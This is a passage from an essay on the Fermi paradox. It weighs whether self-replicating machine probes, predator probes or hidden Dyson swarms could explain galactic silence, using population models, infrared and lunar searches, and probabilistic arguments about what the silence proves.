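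The comparison with cancer understates the danger, because a cancer dies with its patient, while a runaway probe could keep copying itself after killing its makers. The makers might therefore refuse to accept even a very small risk. Wiley also replies that Sagan and Newman imagine a stupid machine. If we can't imagine a group of brilliant and wise humans consuming the Galaxy, he says, we shouldn't expect it of equally intelligent probes. That may be true of the first probes, but later ones might not share their goals.

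Forgan's objection is stronger. A ban has to hold for all civilisations, and for every small group within them that has the technology. If each civilisation has a 99% chance of never building such probes, ten civilisations have a 90% chance of all refraining, but 1,000 have only a 0.004% chance. Sagan and Newman's explanation is therefore plausible if civilisations are rare, which is close to Tipler's original argument.

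### Probes that feed on other probes

Kevin Hand and the astrobiologist Christopher Chyba suggested that mutations might limit the number of probes instead. A probe needs refined metal and working parts, and another probe is a better source of both than an asteroid. Some probes might therefore evolve into predators.

Forgan tested this idea with the Lotka–Volterra equations, which biologists use for animals such as foxes and rabbits. His version has three rules:

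- Ordinary probes, the prey, multiply by copying themselves, but more slowly as they approach the largest number their star system can support. They lose numbers in proportion to how many prey there are multiplied by how many predators there are.
- Predators multiply in proportion to the same product, and a fixed share of them breaks down in each period.
- Both kinds travel between neighbouring stars. More leave when the population is larger or the ships are faster, and fewer when the next star is farther away.

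He ran the model on 500 stars at roughly the Sun's distance from the centre of the Galaxy, starting with 1,800 prey and 1,000 predators at one star. Each star could support 20,000 prey. The populations rose and fell about every nine million years, and the swings gradually died away.

In Forgan's equations, if travel has little effect, the populations settle at about 1,000 prey probes and 430 predator probes per star. Predation removes 95% of the prey but still leaves well over 1,000 probes around every star.

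Forgan's other runs gave the same result, and predators did not empty the Galaxy in any run. When he cut the flow between stars by a factor of a million, the populations took 200 to 400 million years to settle, but the totals were much the same. When he varied the growth rate, the supportable population or the flow from star to star, the totals kept fluctuating.

The growth and death rates are guesses, and the equations allow a population to fall to a thousandth of a probe and then recover. In *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, Chen, Ni and Ong (2022) found a bigger problem. Forgan's predators starve without prey, but a mutated probe could probably still mine asteroids. When Chen and colleagues allowed for that, the predators drove the original probes to extinction. In the paper's example, the predators kept multiplying at three quarters of the original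 rate, so they still filled the Galaxy.

Their model also suggests that a civilisation that wanted its probes to spread should use separate parts of the program to control how a probe recognises its relatives and how it gathers material. If the same part controls both, one mutation could produce a predator that feeds only on other probes, which is the kind most likely to hold the population down. An obvious safeguard, stopping a probe from gathering material once it no longer recognises its relatives, could create this risk by linking the two functions.

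Predators would also have trouble catching up. Wiley points out that probes at the edge of the expansion are always moving outwards, and that predators have to stop and build just as those probes do. Predators that arise east of the home star can't stop the westward expansion. They can only leave a "shadow" of unvisited stars behind them, which probes from another civilisation might fill.

### What the searches would have found

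A Dyson swarm around a Sun-like star should give off waste heat at about 200 to 400 K. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (Ellery, 2025) notes that searches with two infrared satellites, IRAS and ISO, found no swarms. In 2024 a later search, Project Hephaistos, found seven candidates among about five million stars. All seven were red dwarfs that gave off more infrared than expected. A follow-up study soon found radio sources close to three of them in the sky, probably dusty galaxies behind the stars.

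Five million is about 0.005% of the Galaxy's stars. If the search would have caught any large swarm and none of the candidates is real, then we can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about one star in 1.7 million has a large swarm. The Galaxy could still contain up to about 60,000 of them.

The waste-heat searches are also better at detecting hot swarms. A swarm at 300 K glows most strongly at a wavelength of about 10 micrometres. At 30 K, which a patient entity might prefer, the peak is near 100 micrometres. WISE, the satellite that supplied much of the recent data, recorded wavelengths only up to about 22 micrometres. G-HAT, a survey of other galaxies using WISE data, found no obvious case of a galaxy whose inhabitants had turned most of its starlight into waste heat. This is good evidence against machines that use whole galaxies, at least if they run hot, but not against a few thousand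 swarms in each galaxy.

The Moon has the best-searched surface in the Solar System beyond the Earth, and nobody has found an alien artefact there. A computer program trained on images of the Moon picked out the Apollo 15 lander as an anomaly, so automated searches can work. But another method misleadingly marked parts of Mars as possibly artificial, which Ellery takes as a warning about image quality and shadows.

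Small impacts would destroy or bury most objects on the Moon's surface within 40 to 80 million years, although some materials might last 300 million. If a probe landed at a random time in the Moon's 4.5-billion-year history, its ordinary remains would have only about a 2% chance of still being visible. Finding no remains would therefore be strong evidence against recent landings but very weak evidence against earlier ones.

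Traces on asteroids would last longer, but they might be hard to recognise. Ellery analysed the chemistry a replicator would need and found that most of its by-products are useful to it or occur naturally. An efficient machine would leave little waste, and scars from mining could look like ordinary collision damage. Better evidence might come from nuclear reactors on the Moon, which would leave unusual ratios of thorium to neodymium or barium. He also suggests that, in exchange for the material it took, a probe might have buried a gift beneath the Moon's surface, where only a civilisation with serious mining equipment would find it, though no present search could test that.

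### How much the silence proves

Suppose the Galaxy has 100 machine civilisations and each has a 5% chance of having become visible to us. The 5% has to cover both the chance that a civilisation does something noticeable and the chance that our searches would have noticed it. If the civilisations are independent, the probability of silence is

0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006

or about 0.6%. Silence would then be strong evidence that the 100 civilisations don't exist.

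But the civilisations might not be independent. All of them might have found that large swarms are a poor way to compute, or many might descend from one ancestor and share its habits. The next table keeps the 5% chance for each civilisation but sorts them into groups whose members are either all visible or all invisible. The last column assumes that, before looking, you thought the Galaxy was equally likely to have 100 such civilisations or none.

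| How the 100 civilisations behave | Chance of silence | Chance that they exist, given silence |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| In 20 groups of five | 36% | 26% |
| In five groups of 20 | 77% | 44% |
| All alike | 95% | 49% |

If all 100 civilisations behave alike, silence lowers the odds only from 50% to 49%, because together they provide no more evidence than one would.

Instrumental convergence could make the silence more or less informative. If almost every entity wanted more resources and large swarms were the best way to use them, each would have a much higher than 5% chance of being visible, and silence would be strong evidence against their existence. If the best strategy for almost every entity were to run at low temperatures and stay hidden, we would see nothing however many there were.

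### Comparing the explanations

The simplest explanation is that no such entities exist in our Galaxy. It predicts what we see, and it only requires that civilisations able to build them are rare, which nobody can rule out. The fact that we exist and have computers doesn't count against it, because that doesn't show that other civilisations do.

Machine civilisations may also exist but stay at home. Some might, such as one with a modest goal or one afraid of its own copies, but this explains the silence only if nearly all of them do. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, argues that even a civilisation with no wish for an empire has a reason to put backups around other stars. It should do so if the chance of a catastrophe at home, multiplied by the value of what it would lose, is greater than the value of the resources the backups would use. This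 comparison leaves out the danger that the backups become rivals, which Ivliev would limit by controlling how often they copy themselves. Still, he is right that civilisations with different values are unlikely to all make the same choice.

Expansion might also stop by itself. In a model by the physicist Geoffrey Landis, each new colony has a one in three chance of founding more colonies. The colonies that don't can form a shell around those that do, which leaves large parts of the Galaxy empty. Wiley extended the model and found that expansion gets past the shell if colonies sometimes die, or if each has even a 1% chance per step of changing its policy. Barlow adds that probes with a range of 100 light-years would have thousands of stars to choose from and could go back for any region they had missed. Landis's model may describe settlers fairly well, but it fits probes designed to visit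 every star poorly.

Ivliev mainly proposes that any expansion would be quiet. Small probes would use little power, lie dormant for long periods and make only two or three copies each. A 10-kilogram probe at 1% of the speed of light has about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy, which a square kilometre of perfect solar collectors near the Earth would gather in about nine hours. One launch a year for 10,000 years would reach most of the stars within 100 light-years. These figures suggest that a quiet expansion would need few resources, but they don't show how to fit the start of a factory into 10 kilograms, when Freitas needed a seed of 443 tonnes.

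Quiet probes would explain why infrared surveys find nothing, but Ivliev doesn't think they are here. He thinks the simplest explanation is that no old civilisation within reach ever learned to build an industry in space that could run without its makers. This restates the silence and doesn't explain what stopped them. If the probes are as small and inactive as he describes, our failure to find any so far is weak evidence that they never came.

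Machine civilisations might instead be common but too distant to have reached us. Robin Hanson and three colleagues developed this explanation in their 2021 paper on loud and quiet aliens. They imagine "loud" civilisations that expand quickly, last a long time and visibly change the space they occupy, preventing new civilisations from arising there. Humans would then have to appear before the loud ones arrived, which could explain why we appeared so early in the universe's history. They estimate that loud civilisations already control 40 to 50% of the universe's volume, and that we might meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years.

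If copies spread at close to the speed of light, we wouldn't see them until shortly before they reached us, because they would arrive soon after the light that shows them coming. Leaving aside the expansion of the universe, a civilisation that started a billion light-years away and spread at half the speed of light would be visible for a billion years before it reached us. If it spread at 99% of the speed of light, it would be visible for only 10 million years, so it would be no surprise that we don't see it yet.

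This explains the silence without requiring every civilisation to behave alike, but it makes loud civilisations very rare in any one galaxy. For the Milky Way, that is nearly the same as saying none exist. Ivliev notes that this explanation assumes expansion is easy to see. If most expansion were quiet, we could infer less from an empty sky about how far away the nearest entity is.

### Why our survival says little about destroyers

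Deadly probes could also keep the Galaxy quiet by killing young civilisations before anyone heard from them. The fact that we are still here doesn't necessarily rule them out.

If destroyers sterilised 99 of every 100 inhabited planets before intelligence evolved, people on the hundredth would still see a silent sky and find that nothing had killed them. People in a galaxy without destroyers would observe the same thing. The 99 dead planets would have nobody to report a different result, so our survival so far is only weak evidence that our galaxy has no destroyers.

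Some philosophers think that our existence is evidence for theories on which more observers exist. To them, our survival would be evidence against the destroyers by up to a hundred to one in this example. Others give our survival no weight. Astronomers couldn't settle the disagreement by observation, because it is about how to reason from one's own existence.

We can learn a little more from our survival since we became easy to detect, but the period is short. We have been sending strong radio signals for about 100 years. If a destroyer responds to such signals, that is enough time for one to reach it and a weapon to come back from up to 50 light-years away at 99% of the speed of light, or from nine light-years away at a tenth of the speed of light. A destroyer farther away may not have detected our signals yet, or its weapon may still be on the way.
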